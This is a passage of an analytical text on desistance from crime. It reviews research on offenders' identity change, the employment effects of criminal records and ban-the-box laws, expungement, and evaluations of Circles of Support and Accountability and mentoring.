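People who were going straight told their life stories as a "redemption script". They said that the "real me" had been good all along and that their crimes had come from drugs, friends or circumstances. They wanted to put their past to use, for instance by warning younger people. Many also described going straight as a way to defy a system that expected them to fail, so a man who had always seen himself as a rebel could remain one. On this account, a person can reinterpret their old identity instead of replacing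 it. Jermaine, who drew on his gang past in his youth work, fits this account well.

Redemption scripts are not necessarily more accurate than condemnation scripts. Maruna and colleagues thought many active offenders described their prospects quite realistically, and that people going straight may have needed some "positive illusions". The study compared the groups at a single point in time, so it can't show whether optimism helped people stop or whether a year without crime had made them optimistic. Most of the former prisoners Maruna met belonged to neither group, because they were drifting in and out of crime.

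In Cheliotis and Giannoulis (2025), *Interview of Prof. Shadd Maruna*, Maruna says that people need new experiences that contradict their old story about themselves, such as a chance to lead or to help someone. He does not think they can simply adopt a better story, and he complains that some programmes tell prisoners to change their narrative.

### The feared self

Raymond Paternoster and Shawn Bushway's 2009 identity theory of desistance gives a larger role to the decision to change. They based the theory on existing research rather than a sample of their own. *Within-Individual Change in Arrests in a Sample of Serious Offenders* (Na, Paternoster and Bachman, 2015) sets out the theory's steps and tests part of it.

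Suppose a man of 35 loses his job in March, his girlfriend leaves him in June, and in October his brother stops lending him money. As long as he blames the foreman, the girlfriend and the brother, he sees no reason to live differently. One night he decides that the way he lives caused all three losses. He imagines himself at 55, ill and alone in a hostel. Paternoster and Bushway call this linking of failures the "crystallization of discontent", and the man in the hostel is his "feared self".

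Fear gives the man a reason to change, and he also begins to imagine a better self. He then has to convince other people that he means it, so he avoids his old partners in crime, gets treatment for his drinking and accepts dull part-time work. He is likely to attract a law-abiding partner or make good use of a job only after he has begun to change in these ways. He can also desist without a partner or a steady job, getting by on temporary work and help from his family.

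Weaver objects that the theory neglects how existing relationships can set off a change. In this example, two of the three failures that the man linked together involved his girlfriend and his brother, so he did not reach his decision entirely on his own.

### Whether the decision has to come first

The theories differ most on what starts the process:

| Theory | What comes first | What happens to identity |
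|---|---|---|
| Sampson and Laub | A new tie, such as a marriage or a job | It may change later, as a result |
| Giordano and colleagues | Openness to change, then a hook | A new self develops with the help of the hook |
| Maruna | Experiences that contradict the old story | The person reinterprets the past and keeps a sense of continuity |
| Paternoster and Bushway | Fear of a future self | It has to change before new ties can help |

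Sampson and Laub think some men desist "by default", without deciding to, but Paternoster and Bushway think nobody desists without intending to change.

Na and colleagues argue that Laub and Sampson's own interviews support the identity theory. Michael, one of the Boston men, said he joined the military because he would otherwise have gone back to his old gang, so he had evidently decided to change before military service could affect him. Norman, another of the men, changed largely because he was afraid of losing his wife and children. Na and colleagues interpret this fear as a feared self, but Norman's case supports Laub and Sampson at least as well, because he could only fear losing his family once he had one.

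They also point to the Norwegian men whose offending fell before they married or found steady work, but police records cannot show that a change of identity caused the drop.

Natural experiments are stronger evidence against the view that inner change must come first. The parolees displaced by Katrina, the people who returned to Charlotte while old associates were in jail, and the expectant fathers in Washington State all did better after events that did not depend on a prior change of identity.

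People may still have decided to stop after the event. An expectant father may resolve to stop when he hears the news, but arrest records would look the same if he just had less time to go out. The event may also have helped mainly people who already wanted to change. For example, Vernon, the parolee who kept relapsing in New Orleans, wanted to change before he moved but seems to have managed it only afterward.

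### Stories told afterwards

Most of the evidence that a change of identity leads people to stop offending comes from their own explanations, often given years later. These explanations may be a result of stopping rather than a record of what caused it. A man who stopped because his wife kept him at home still has to explain his new life to his children, his employer and himself, and he may prefer to say that he decided to stop.

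People may also learn their account of how they changed from others. One woman in the Ohio study described what Narcotics Anonymous had taught her in such detail that the interviewer found her almost "programmed". She may have been sincere, and the programme may have helped her, but if former addicts learn the same account in treatment, hearing it from many of them adds little evidence that it is correct.

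*Desistance for a Long-Term Drug-Involved Sample of Adult Offenders* draws on interviews conducted between 2009 and 2011 with people who had left prison in the early 1990s. The vast majority of those who had given up crime and drugs said their identity had changed first. The identity theory predicts this order, but the interviewees were recalling events from as much as two decades earlier.

Interviews with only those who stopped offending can exaggerate how much a decision to stop helps, even if everyone remembers accurately. Suppose 200 men leave prison and 120 of them have firmly decided to stop. Forty of these 120 do stop, and so do 20 of the other 80. A researcher who later interviews only the 60 who stopped misses the 80 who decided to stop but failed, and finds that 40 of the 60, or two thirds, had made a decision first. If 14 of the other 20 wrongly remember making one too, the figure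 rises to 90 percent. Yet a decision raised the chance of stopping only from 25 to 33 percent.

### Asking people before the outcome

Prospective studies avoid this problem by recording people's outlook first and then following everyone, including those who fail. *Chicken and Egg of Subjective and Social Factors in Desistance From Crime* (LeBel, Burnett and colleagues, 2008) uses interviews with 130 men who had repeatedly committed property offences and were about to leave nine British prisons. The interviewers asked the men about their hopes and what they thought might stop them from going straight. Ten years later, the researchers traced 126 of the men in criminal records and checked for new convictions and imprisonment.

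LeBel and colleagues found that the men's outlook before release predicted reoffending both directly and indirectly, through its effect on their social circumstances after release. A hopeful man may, for example, look harder for work, and the job may then help keep him out of trouble. Marriage may similarly reduce crime partly by changing which friends a man sees.

The study shows that outlook is not just a story people invent after they succeed. But hope may predict success without causing it. A prisoner with a loyal wife and a job waiting for him has more reason to hope than one who will sleep in a hostel, and he would probably do better even if he were gloomy.

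Na and colleagues repeatedly measured the self-image of 1,044 people with drug problems who had left Delaware prisons in the 1990s. They interviewed them up to five years after release and followed their arrests until 2008. When people thought better of themselves, they used drugs less, even after the researchers accounted for work, relationships, treatment and other differences. The link between self-image and arrests weakened after the same adjustments and was no longer statistically significant.

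The identity theory would predict part of that weakening, since a better self-image is supposed to work partly by leading people to seek treatment and find jobs. A more serious problem is that the interviewers asked people whether they felt useless, proud or like a failure, not whether they saw themselves as criminals. A burglar who is proud of his skill would score better than a man who has just linked his failures together and become afraid of his future, although Paternoster and Bushway would say the frightened man had taken the first step towards desistance.

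Rocque, Posick and Paternoster, in *Identities through Time*, ran a similar test on young people from the general population. According to Na and colleagues, those whose self-image improved offended less, even after adjustment for other influences. Like the link that Copp and colleagues found in Toledo, this does not show which change came first, because a young person may start to think better of himself after he stops getting into trouble.

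### From individual stories to a social movement

Maruna has since come to see desistance as more than an individual change. In *Redeeming desistance*, Maruna (2025) recalls that the early work on redemption scripts appeared at a very punitive time, when the public and some academics doubted that offenders could be redeemed, so showing that people could change was an important argument. But a focus on personal stories can make stopping look like a matter of willpower. *Desistance is dead, long live desistance?* accepts the criticism that the field has paid too little attention to social and political conditions.

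The stories also depend on where people live. Maruna told Cheliotis and Giannoulis that people borrow them from religion, folk tales, films and books, so researchers should not expect a script from Liverpool in the 1990s to apply everywhere. He has examined at least 50 studies with similar methods and thinks a systematic comparison could show what their stories have in common.

Maruna (2017), in *Desistance as a Social Movement*, compares former prisoners to members of the civil rights movement and people recovering from addiction. Each former prisoner has to cope with stigma, but millions share it and can campaign against it together. In Britain, former prisoners lead groups such as User Voice, which had set up elected prisoner councils in about 30 prisons. A prisoner who sits on a council may begin to see himself as a representative, and his work there gives him reason to.

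Maruna's argument that such groups help people desist is plausible but has little direct evidence. He relies partly on research in which speaking out improved the self-esteem of people in other stigmatised groups, which does not show that it reduces crime. He also acknowledges that people who keep retelling their past may find it hard to leave behind, and that some prominent speakers have relapsed, partly because of the pressure on them.

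### How much a decision can do

Agency is a person's capacity to make choices and act on them. Giordano and colleagues propose that it matters most for people who are neither very advantaged nor very disadvantaged. They compare Stacy with two other women. Angie had decided to change, but she also had supportive parents, did well when she returned to school and later earned a good salary as an office manager. With so much help, she might have managed without much resolve. Nicole loved her three children and wanted a home and a job, but she was homeless, addicted to crack and sought by the police, and she had almost nothing to build on. Stacy had a mother who paid the bills and some experience as a roofer, so her determination could make more of a difference.

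This hypothesis is sensible, but three cases chosen to illustrate it cannot confirm it. Giordano and colleagues also cited Uggen's result for older offenders as a sign that jobs help people who are ready to change, but that result has not held up.

The evidence shows that a change of identity does not always have to come first, since events that people did not choose have reduced crime. It also suggests that wanting to stop is seldom enough without somewhere to live, a way to earn money and some distance from old associates. A decision to stop probably still helps, mainly because it leads people to look for such opportunities and use them. For example, Tony, another of the Ohio respondents, had not decided to stop, even though his wife had asked him to change with her or separate. He had no interest in a law-abiding life and expected to sell drugs again. The same friends who had collected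 him from prison the last three times were coming to collect him again.

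## Criminal records, stigma and recognition by others

A person who has decided to stop offending still needs other people to give him work, a home and some trust, and many of them will check his criminal record first. Maruna cites an estimate that about 70 million Americans have a record of some kind, roughly as many as have a university degree. Anyone can find many of these records online, often with a police photograph. Maruna considers stigma the main obstacle to former prisoners rejoining society.

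A criminal record can undo desistance by making it harder to get the jobs and housing that seem to support it. Depending on the state, American law can keep people with a felony conviction out of public housing and jobs in health care, childcare and government. Private employers and landlords can also turn them away. A man who can't rent a room may go back to the friends he was avoiding. If employers keep rejecting him, he may conclude that people will always see him as a thief and that he might as well steal. Labelling theory holds that official punishment can cause crime by changing how others treat a person and how he sees himself.

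Shadd Maruna and Stephen Farrall distinguish primary desistance, in which a person stops offending, from secondary desistance, in which he also comes to see himself as someone who doesn't offend. The criminologist Fergus McNeill added tertiary desistance, in which other people accept the person as a member of their community. A burglar who has stolen nothing for a year has reached primary desistance. He reaches secondary desistance when he thinks of himself as a plumber, and tertiary desistance when customers who know about his past trust him with their keys.

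The numbered stages don't have to happen in order. Jermaine gave up crime but kept his gang identity, and a man may first start to think of himself as a plumber because a customer trusts him.

### Applying for work with a record

In *The Mark of a Criminal Record*, Pager (2003) tested how employers react to a record by sending two pairs of young men, one pair black and the other white, to apply for entry-level jobs with 350 employers in and around Milwaukee. All four were 23-year-old college students, and Pager gave them similar, invented work histories. The men in each pair applied to the same employers a day apart, and one of them claimed to have served 18 months in prison for possessing cocaine with intent to sell it. They swapped roles every week so that differences in charm or appearance would even out.

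Pager counted how often employers called back or offered a job on the spot. The last two columns of the table show what these rates would mean for a man who kept applying, assuming each employer decided independently.

| Applicant | Callback rate | Applications per callback | Chance of at least one callback in ten applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| White, no record | 34% | 3 | 98% |
| White, record | 17% | 6 | 84% |
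| Black, no record | 14% | 7 | 78% |
| Black, record | About 5% | 20 | 40% |

White applicants with a record were called back at least as often as black applicants without one. A record halved the callback rate for white applicants and cut it by nearly two thirds for black applicants, though the difference between these effects was not statistically significant. *Sequencing Disadvantage* (Pager 2009) reports clearer evidence from New York that the effect of a record depends on race.

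Pager assigned the records, so drinking or unreliability cannot explain the result, though they might explain a similar one in a survey of former prisoners. Some economists had used unemployment insurance files to argue that prison itself lowers employment by 4 percent at most. Their estimates and Pager's could both be right, because a man whom one employer rejects can apply to others, though he may have to take a worse job. Rose (2021), in *Does Banning the Box Help Ex-Offenders Get Jobs?*, found that convictions reduce employment and earnings, partly because people move into lower-paying industries where employers are less likely to check for a record. Such jobs seem to do little to prevent reoffending.

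Employers in Pager's experiment made little effort to find out whether an applicant had changed. About three quarters asked about convictions on their forms, although Wisconsin law lets them consider only convictions closely related to the job. Only four of the 350 checked references. A few welcomed applicants with records, including one owner who thought men just out of prison worked harder because they didn't want to go back.

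Even an accusation can put employers off. Pager describes a 1962 experiment by Richard Schwartz and Jerome Skolnick in which employers were less willing to consider a man acquitted of assault, even if he enclosed a letter from the judge confirming the acquittal.

### Guilty, but not a convicted felon

Florida's courts provide evidence on whether being labeled a felon leads to more crime. Judges there can put someone on probation for a felony without formally convicting him. That person keeps his civil rights and is not legally required to call himself a convicted felon.

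*Labeling of Convicted Felons and Its Consequences for Recidivism* (Chiricos, Barrick and colleagues, 2007) studied 95,919 people whom Florida courts put on probation between 2000 and 2002. According to Florida State University's *When criminal label closes doors, felons more likely to re-offend*, judges withheld the conviction in about 60 percent of cases. Within two years of completing their sentences, 19 percent of the whole sample had reoffended, and the rate was higher among those with a formal conviction.

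The label seemed to do most harm to women, white people and those over 30 at their first conviction. It multiplied the odds of reoffending by 19 percent more for women than for men, so if it raised a man's odds by 10 percent, it would raise a woman's by about 31 percent. Chiricos suggests that these groups had more to lose. Pager's figures fit this explanation for race, since a record reduced callbacks by 17 per 100 applications for white applicants and by only about 9 for black applicants.

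Selection is a problem here too, because a judge may spare a man whose employer speaks for him in court, and researchers cannot adjust for what only the judge saw. The study is therefore weaker evidence of cause than Pager's, though unlike Pager's it measures reoffending. It also cannot separate the effect of lost jobs from that of a changed self-image.

### Taking the question off the form

Many American states and cities have passed "ban the box" laws, which remove the question about convictions from job application forms. Employers can still check records later, but supporters hope employers will be less likely to reject someone they have already met.

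In *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent about 15,000 online job applications from fictitious young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box laws took effect there in 2015. They randomly varied whether each applicant had a felony conviction and whether he had a distinctly black or white name.

Agan and Starr (2017), in *The Effect of Criminal Records on Access to Employment*, looked only at employers that asked about convictions before ban-the-box laws took effect. They called back 13.6 percent of applicants without a conviction and 8.5 percent of those with one, although the crimes were minor, such as a small theft or drug possession. Race made little difference. The callback rates were 14.0 percent for white men and 13.1 percent for black men without a conviction, and 8.3 percent for white men and 8.6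 percent for black men with one.

Among employers that had asked about criminal records, white applicants received 7 percent more callbacks than similar black applicants before the laws removed the question, and 43 percent more afterwards. Agan and Starr accounted for other changes over the same months by comparing these employers with ones that had never asked. *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Statistical Discrimination* (Agan and Starr, 2016), an earlier version of the study, shows that black men without a record lost callbacks and white men with a record gained them.

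The likely explanation is statistical discrimination, in which employers who can't see an applicant's record guess it from race. This is illegal, and the guesses seem to be greatly exaggerated. Agan and Starr cite estimates that 25 percent of black Americans and 6 percent of other Americans have a felony conviction. If employers guessed from these shares and otherwise behaved as before, they would call back about 12.3 percent of black applicants and 13.3 percent of white ones, a gap of 8 percent. Adding the gap that existed before the laws raises this to about 15 percent. If employers assumed that every black applicant had a record and no white applicant did, the gap would be 60 percent. The actual gap was 43 percent, closer to 60 percent than to 15. The shares among young male applicants will differ from those in the whole population, but probably not by enough to explain a gap that large.

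Studies disagree on whether the laws changed how many people actually have jobs:

- Doleac and Hansen, in *Does “Ban the Box” Help or Hurt Low-Skilled Workers?*, found that the laws reduced employment by 3.4 percentage points among young, low-skilled black men and by 2.3 points among similar Hispanic men.
- Shoag and Veuger (2016), in *Banning the Box*, found that employment rose by up to 4 percent in high-crime neighbourhoods and that black men gained overall, although employers began to ask for more experience.
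- *Revisiting the Unintended Consequences of Ban the Box*, a US Census Bureau working paper, corrected errors in Doleac and Hansen's list of laws. The fall in employment remained in one national survey but not in another, much larger one.
- Robert Kaestner and a colleague at the University of Chicago found no significant link between the laws and employment among less-educated men of any race, according to the trade publication HR Dive.

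There is strong evidence that ban-the-box laws increased racial discrimination in callbacks, because Agan and Starr controlled everything employers could see about the applicants. The evidence that the laws greatly reduced minority employment is much weaker. Many of them cover only government jobs, and even before they took effect, only 36 percent of Agan and Starr's applications went to private employers that asked about convictions.

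The laws also seem to do little for the people they are meant to help. Rose found that a 2013 Seattle law had a negligible effect on the employment and earnings of people with records, probably because employers checked records later in the hiring process.

### When an old record stops predicting arrest

An employer has some reason to ask about a recent conviction, since people who have just offended are more likely than others to offend. Researchers have estimated how long this remains true by comparing hazards of arrest. The hazard in a given year is the share of people arrested that year among those who had stayed free of arrest until then.

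Suppose police arrest 1,000 men for the first time at age 18. The table shows their hazard over time alongside the yearly arrest rate among all men of the same age.

| Year after the arrest | Men not yet rearrested | Rearrested during the year | Hazard | All men of that age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | 200 | 20.0% | 5.0% |
| Second | 800 | 120 | 15.0% | 4.8% |
| Third | 680 | 68 | 10.0% | 4.6% |
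| Fourth | 612 | 43 | 7.0% | 4.4% |
| Fifth | 569 | 28 | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| Sixth | 541 | 19 | 3.5% | 4.0% |

After five years without an arrest, these men are no more likely to be arrested than other men their age. The hazard in the sixth year is the 19 men arrested that year divided by the 541 who had gone five years without an arrest, rather than by all 1,000, because an employer considering such a man needs to know how others like him fared.

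A falling hazard of rearrest doesn't prove that anyone has changed. The men at highest risk tend to be rearrested early and leave the group being measured, so the hazard would fall even if each man's own risk stayed the same. This matters for theories of desistance, but not for an employer, who only needs to know the risk among the men who remain.

Alfred Blumstein and Kiminori Nakamura (2009), in *Redemption in the Presence of Widespread Criminal Background Checks*, compared the risk of a new arrest among people first arrested in New York State in 1980 with the risk of arrest in the general population. For those first arrested at 18, the risk fell to that of the general population after 7.7 years without a new arrest if the first arrest was for robbery, 4.3 years if it was for aggravated assault and 3.8 years if it was for burglary.

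People who have never been arrested are a stricter benchmark than the general population, which includes many people with records. Megan Kurlychek, Robert Brame and Shawn Bushway used this benchmark in *Scarlet Letters and Recidivism* (2006), a study of young men in Philadelphia. After six or seven years without an arrest, men with a record had only a slightly higher risk than men without one. The waiting time therefore depends partly on how much extra risk an employer will accept.

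These waiting times may be too short for people with long records, since Blumstein and Nakamura studied people arrested for the first time. If the data miss deaths and moves to other states, the risk of rearrest would also appear to fall sooner than it does.

### Clearing the record

Expungement seals a conviction or removes it from public view. *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (Prescott and Starr, 2020) uses data on sealed records in Michigan, which researchers can rarely see. Only 6.5 percent of eligible people had their records cleared within five years of qualifying. Those who did committed very few crimes afterwards, and their crime rates compared well with the general population's. Within a year, their wages were on average more than 22 percent higher than their earlier wage trend predicted, mainly because people with little or no work found jobs or steadier employment.

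These people may be unusual, because those who find out that they qualify and complete an application are probably more organised than most. They may also apply just as they start looking seriously for work, in which case their wages might have risen anyway. The low crime rate is good evidence that clearing these people's records poses little danger to the public, but it doesn't show that clearing records reduces crime.

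Some states now clear certain records without an application. Prescott and Starr listed Pennsylvania, Utah, California, New Jersey and Michigan in a 2021 presentation. Automatic clearing is a better test of the policy because it also reaches people who would never have applied.

Clearing criminal records has had disappointing results so far. Amanda Agan, Andrew Garin and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Erase the Mark of a Criminal Record?*, found that removing an existing record did not improve employment on average. The exception was work through gig platforms, which often check records but do little other screening. The researchers suggest that a record harms people early and that the harm is hard to undo. For example, a man who has spent ten years in casual jobs because of a conviction still has the same work history after the state seals his record.

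The same team studied a related policy in San Joaquin County, California, where officials reduced old felonies to misdemeanours. People who had probably asked for the reduction did better at work, but the larger group whose felonies officials reduced without being asked did not, as one would expect if the applicants were unusual. Telling some people in the larger group about the change made no difference, so not knowing about it is unlikely to explain the result. The Michigan applicants may still have benefited from expungement, for example if a particular employer was ready to hire them once their records were clear, but their 22 percent gain is a poor guide to what automatic clearing would do for everyone else.

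### What employers gain, and what it costs

A criminal record becomes less useful to an employer quickly as it ages. In the example of the 1,000 men, an employer who rejects 100 of them in the first year turns away 20 who will be arrested that year, compared with 5 among 100 ordinary applicants, and 80 who will not. If he rejects 100 of the remaining men in the sixth year, he turns away 96 or 97 who will not be arrested, and ordinary applicants are no safer. Many of the arrests would also be unrelated to the job.

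This is a good argument for letting employers ask only about recent convictions, with exceptions where an older conviction bears on the job, such as fraud for a job handling money. Employers would still get most of the useful information. They would probably also guess less from race about who has a record than if every record were hidden at the first stage, though the Agan and Starr experiment did not test this.

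A time limit would do little for someone just out of prison, when his record is most informative and his risk of relapse is highest. The New York job programme seemed to help most in those early months. An employer who hires him then takes a real risk, which a certificate from a demanding programme, a subsidy or insurance against losses could reduce.

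## Circles of Support and mentoring

A wife, a workmate or a new neighbour may help a man stop offending, but some people leave prison with little chance of finding any of them. Men convicted of sexual offences against children are an extreme case, because most people who learn of their record want nothing to do with them. In a Circle of Support and Accountability, a group of trained volunteers tries to provide the missing relationship by meeting one such man regularly for about a year.

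The first circle formed in Ontario, Canada, in 1994, when a man with a long history of abusing children left prison at the end of his sentence with no probation officer. The Minnesota Department of Corrections' *An Outcome Evaluation of Minnesota Circles of Support and Accountability (MnCoSA)* (2012) describes how a Mennonite pastor responded to the public outcry by asking several members of his congregation to help the man settle. A prison service chaplain helped form a second circle in Toronto later that year, and Quakers brought the idea to Britain in 2002.

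### How a circle works

The released man is called the "core member". In England and Wales, the prison and probation service (HMPPS) sets the rules in its *Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) Policy Framework* (2023). The core member normally has to be at high risk of causing serious harm, socially isolated and willing to take part. Four to six volunteers, ideally from his own area, make up the inner circle. His probation officer and other professionals on his case form an outer circle, and a trained coordinator passes information between the two. Before the regular meetings begin, the professionals tell the volunteers about his offences and what tends to lead to them.

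The circle meets weekly at first, then fortnightly, then monthly. *Community-based approaches to sexual offender reintegration* (Richards, 2020) reports that meetings usually have no set format and mostly cover the man's aims and whatever he is struggling with. The volunteers help him find somewhere to live, a job or a hobby, and give him practice at ordinary socialising. They also ask about his past offences and his sexual thoughts.

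Suppose he mentions that he has started walking a neighbour's son home from school. The volunteers question him about it and tell the coordinator, who has to inform the probation officer within 24 hours, or by the end of the working day if the danger seems imminent. The officer then considers whether to send him back to prison. Missing a meeting is not an offence in itself, but the officer has to find out why it happened, because it may mean his risk is rising.

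A man who knows that his volunteers will report him may keep quiet about the things they most need to hear. Reporting also complicates research on circles, because a circle that works as intended may uncover offences that nobody would otherwise have noticed.

### The first results

Two Canadian studies found much lower reoffending among men who had joined a circle. Wilson, Picheca and Prinzo (2007) matched 60 men from the original Ontario project with 60 similar men who had not joined one. Over about four and a half years, sexual reoffending was 70 percent lower among the men in circles, violent reoffending 57 percent lower and reoffending of any kind 35 percent lower. Wilson, Cortoni and McWhinnie (2009), in *Circles of Support & Accountability*, repeated the comparison across Canada with 44 men in each group, followed for an average of 35 months. The reductions in the same three categories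 were 83, 73 and 71 percent.

The researchers matched the men on risk and earlier treatment, among other things, but a man who agrees to answer questions from five strangers every week may be more determined to stop offending than one who doesn't. Minnesota's prison department addressed this with a randomised trial. Staff asked eligible prisoners whether they wanted a circle, then chose by lot among those who said yes, so both groups consisted of willing men. The volunteers could not take on every man who wanted a circle, so some would have gone without one even if there had been no lottery.

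The department's interim report covers 31 men in each group, followed for an average of two years:

| Outcome | Circle | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Rearrest for any offence | 39% | 65% |
| Rearrest for a sexual offence | 0% | 3% |
| New conviction | 26% | 45% |
| New prison sentence | 10% | 26% |
| Return to prison for breaking supervision rules | 48% | 68% |
| Any return to prison | 48% | 61% |

The figures for breaking supervision rules cover only the men under intensive supervision. Every outcome favoured the circles, but only the difference in rearrests was statistically significant before adjustment for other characteristics. Many of the prevented arrests were for minor matters. Failing to keep their sex offender registration up to date accounted for 18 of the control group's 51 arrests and 7 of the circle group's 23. Volunteers help a man when they remind him to register, but this is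 different from preventing him from abusing a child.

*Can Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) Significantly Reduce Sexual Recidivism?* (Duwe, 2018) reports the final results, with 50 men in each group. The risk of rearrest for a sexual offence was 88 percent lower in the circle group, and four measures of general reoffending were 49 to 57 percent lower. The follow-up averaged about six years, according to *Evaluating Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) in England and Wales* (Costello, Opoku and colleagues, 2024).

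### Why 88 percent is less certain than it sounds

In the interim results, police had rearrested one man in the control group for a sexual offence and none of the 31 men in the circle group. This 100 percent reduction is almost no evidence that circles work, because a single arrest would have had an even chance of falling in the control group if circles had no effect. Zero arrests also does not show that the men in circles had zero risk. If each had a 9 percent risk of such an arrest, nearly three times the rate in the control group, there would still be about a 5 percent chance of seeing none.

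The same arrest accounts for most of the interim estimate of savings. The department calculated that circles had saved the state $363,211, based on a cost of $290,000 per sexual offence. Without that arrest, the saving would have been roughly $73,000.

The final trial had more men and a longer follow-up, but sexual rearrests are rare enough for the problem to remain. As an illustration, one arrest among 50 men in circles and eight among 50 others would give a reduction of 87.5 percent, close to the published figure. The risk in the circle group is then 0.125 times the risk in the control group. Statisticians measure the uncertainty of such a ratio on a logarithmic scale, where the standard error is

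√(1/1 + 1/8 − 1/50 − 1/50) = 1.04.

Nearly all of this comes from the first term, 1 divided by the number of arrests in the circle group. Dividing and multiplying 0.125 by e^(1.96 × 1.04), or about 7.7, gives the usual 95 percent range for the ratio, 0.016 to 0.96. The true reduction could therefore be anywhere from 4 to 98 percent. With ten times as many men and arrests, the range would narrow to between 76 and 93 percent.

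With two more arrests in the circle group, the reduction in this example would fall to 63 percent and would no longer be statistically significant. The trial is therefore decent evidence that circles did some good in Minnesota, but it doesn't reliably show how much. The results for general reoffending are based on more events and are more reliable, though the department that ran the programme also evaluated it.

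### A much larger comparison

For years, few other studies could show conclusively whether Circles reduce reoffending. The College of Policing's *Circles of support and accountability for sex offenders* summarises a review of 15 studies, of which 11 had no control group and only one was randomised. In *Do CoSA Work?*, Kitson-Boyce (2018) noted the argument that the evidence was still too limited to show an effect on sexual reoffending.

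The largest evaluation so far found no benefit. The Ministry of Justice's *Evaluating Circles of Support and Accountability (CoSA) in England and Wales* (2026) compared 533 men who joined circles between 2005 and 2020 with tens of thousands of similar men who did not. Over five years, 33 percent of the men in circles and 32 percent of the others committed a proven sexual offence. For offences of any kind, the figures were 38 and 37 percent.

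The Ministry of Justice concludes that there is no clear evidence that circles did or did not affect reoffending, but this is too cautious about large effects. The margin of error for sexual offences runs from 3 fewer offenders per 100 men to 5 more, so it allows a reduction of about a tenth at most. Hidden differences between the groups could bias the comparison, but they could not hide a 70 percent reduction like the Canadian one. Since 33 percent of the men in circles sexually reoffended, a reduction that large would mean their risk without a circle was 33 ÷ 0.3, or 110 percent, which is impossible.

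Circles could still have a smaller benefit. The researchers matched the men on many recorded characteristics, but probation officers choose men for circles partly because they are isolated and worrying, and the records may not capture all of the officers' concerns. The measure of sexual reoffending also includes breaches of court orders, which volunteers are well placed to notice, so circles might prevent some assaults while exposing more breaches. An earlier study in south-east England, described by Costello and colleagues, is consistent with this. It found that 71 men in circles had fewer reconvictions for violence and for sexual offences involving physical contact than 71 matched men. In the national data, however, men in circles who reoffended sexually committed no fewer offences of the most serious class than other reoffenders.

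Men who completed their circle did somewhat better, with 28 percent committing a sexual offence. By subtraction, the figure for those who did not complete it was about 41 percent. This gap is poor evidence that finishing a circle helps, because a man who reoffends is likely to leave his circle early, by choice or because he is in prison. Compared with similar men who had never joined a circle, the completers' advantage was only 2 percentage points and not significant.

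Circles may have achieved more in Canada because the men there had no official supervision and would have been completely isolated without a circle. This doesn't explain the results in Minnesota, where most men in both groups were under intensive supervision. Those results are more likely due to chance and the small numbers.

Men in circles seem to become less lonely. Circles UK's *Evidence of Effectiveness*, a page by the charity that oversees British circles, cites an evaluation in which 56 percent became less isolated and 67 percent improved in emotional wellbeing. The evaluation had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have improved anyway as they spent more time out of prison. If circles do relieve loneliness but reoffending stays about the same, loneliness may be a less important cause of sexual offending than the founders of circles assumed.

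### Mentors

Mentoring offers a similar tie on a smaller scale. Usually one adult meets a released prisoner or a young offender every week or so. In 2007 Darrick Jolliffe and David Farrington reviewed 18 studies of mentoring for the British Home Office and found that it reduced reoffending by roughly 4 to 10 percent on average, though the better-designed studies showed no significant effect. The benefit appeared only in studies that counted offences while the mentoring was still going on, which suggests that the benefit did not outlast the relationship.

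A mentor who leaves early may do harm. Jean Grossman and Jean Rhodes studied this in 2002 using data from a randomised trial of Big Brothers Big Sisters, an American programme that pairs children with adult volunteers. Young people whose mentor stayed for at least a year gained the most. Those whose pairing ended within three months came to think less of themselves than young people who had never had a mentor. Part of this difference may arise because difficult children drive mentors away, which Grossman and Rhodes could only partly adjust for. The finding concerns self-worth rather than crime, but it is a warning for any programme whose volunteers are likely to leave early. Minnesota, for example, recruited many of its circle volunteers from local colleges, where students move away after graduating.

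Some mentors are former offenders. Farrall (2021), in *International Perspectives and Lessons Learned on Desistance*, recommends making more use of them, arguing that moving from receiving help to giving it may strengthen a former offender's new identity. If so, the mentor may gain as much as the person he mentors, as Jermaine seems to have done from his youth work. A former prisoner can also tell a newly released man which hostel to avoid, and his example shows that someone with a record can stop offending. The benefit to mentors is hard to test because programmes choose people who are already doing well.

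In Townsville, Australia, Elders mentor Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander men released after sexual offences, and try to reconnect them with their land and spiritual traditions. Richards studied how the programme works but did not measure reoffending, because few men had taken part. One unresolved question was how much the Elders should tell probation officers about what the men said to them. Circles choose to report such information, although this reduces trust somewhat.

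### What a built tie has and lacks

The main advantage of a deliberately built tie is that a volunteer can be found even for a man whom nobody would marry or hire, so he doesn't have to improve first. The volunteers know his record from the start, so he has no secret to protect, and their company is a small first experience of acceptance by the community. They are also trained to notice signs of danger, which a new girlfriend might not be. For some of these men, a relationship with a woman who has young children would itself be a warning sign.

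The tie between a circle and its core member is weaker in most other respects. A man's workmates see him for forty hours a week and his wife sees him every day, while a circle meets weekly at best, though in the Canadian model one volunteer has daily contact with the core member for the first two or three months. He also has less to lose by reoffending, because the volunteers were going to leave within a year or so anyway, whereas a man with a job and a family could lose his wage, his home and his children. The volunteers don't need anything from him either. A daughter needs her father to collect her and a roofer needs his workmate to hold the ladder, but a core member mostly receives help, which makes it hard for him to come to see himself differently.

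HMPPS treats the end of a circle as a significant change in a man's life, and requires his probation officer to reassess his risk and plan other support. A man whose circle has led to a job or friendships may no longer need it by then, but others lose the only company they had. Richards notes that some men with very great needs stay in a circle far longer than the intended 12 to 18 months.

### Programmes that brought delinquents together

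A well-meant programme with regular contact can still do harm. In the Cambridge-Somerville Youth Study, which began near Boston in 1939, researchers paired similar boys and tossed a coin to decide which boy in each pair would get a counsellor. The counsellors visited the boys and their families for about five years on average. About thirty years later, the criminologist Joan McCord traced the 506 boys. Those who had received help were no less likely than the others to have a criminal conviction, and they had done worse on several other measures, including alcoholism.

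McCord later found that the harm was concentrated among boys whom the programme had sent to summer camp more than once. The camps may have given troublesome boys a chance to impress one another. But staff did not choose the campers at random, so the boys they sent repeatedly may already have been heading for trouble, even if they had resembled their partners at the start.

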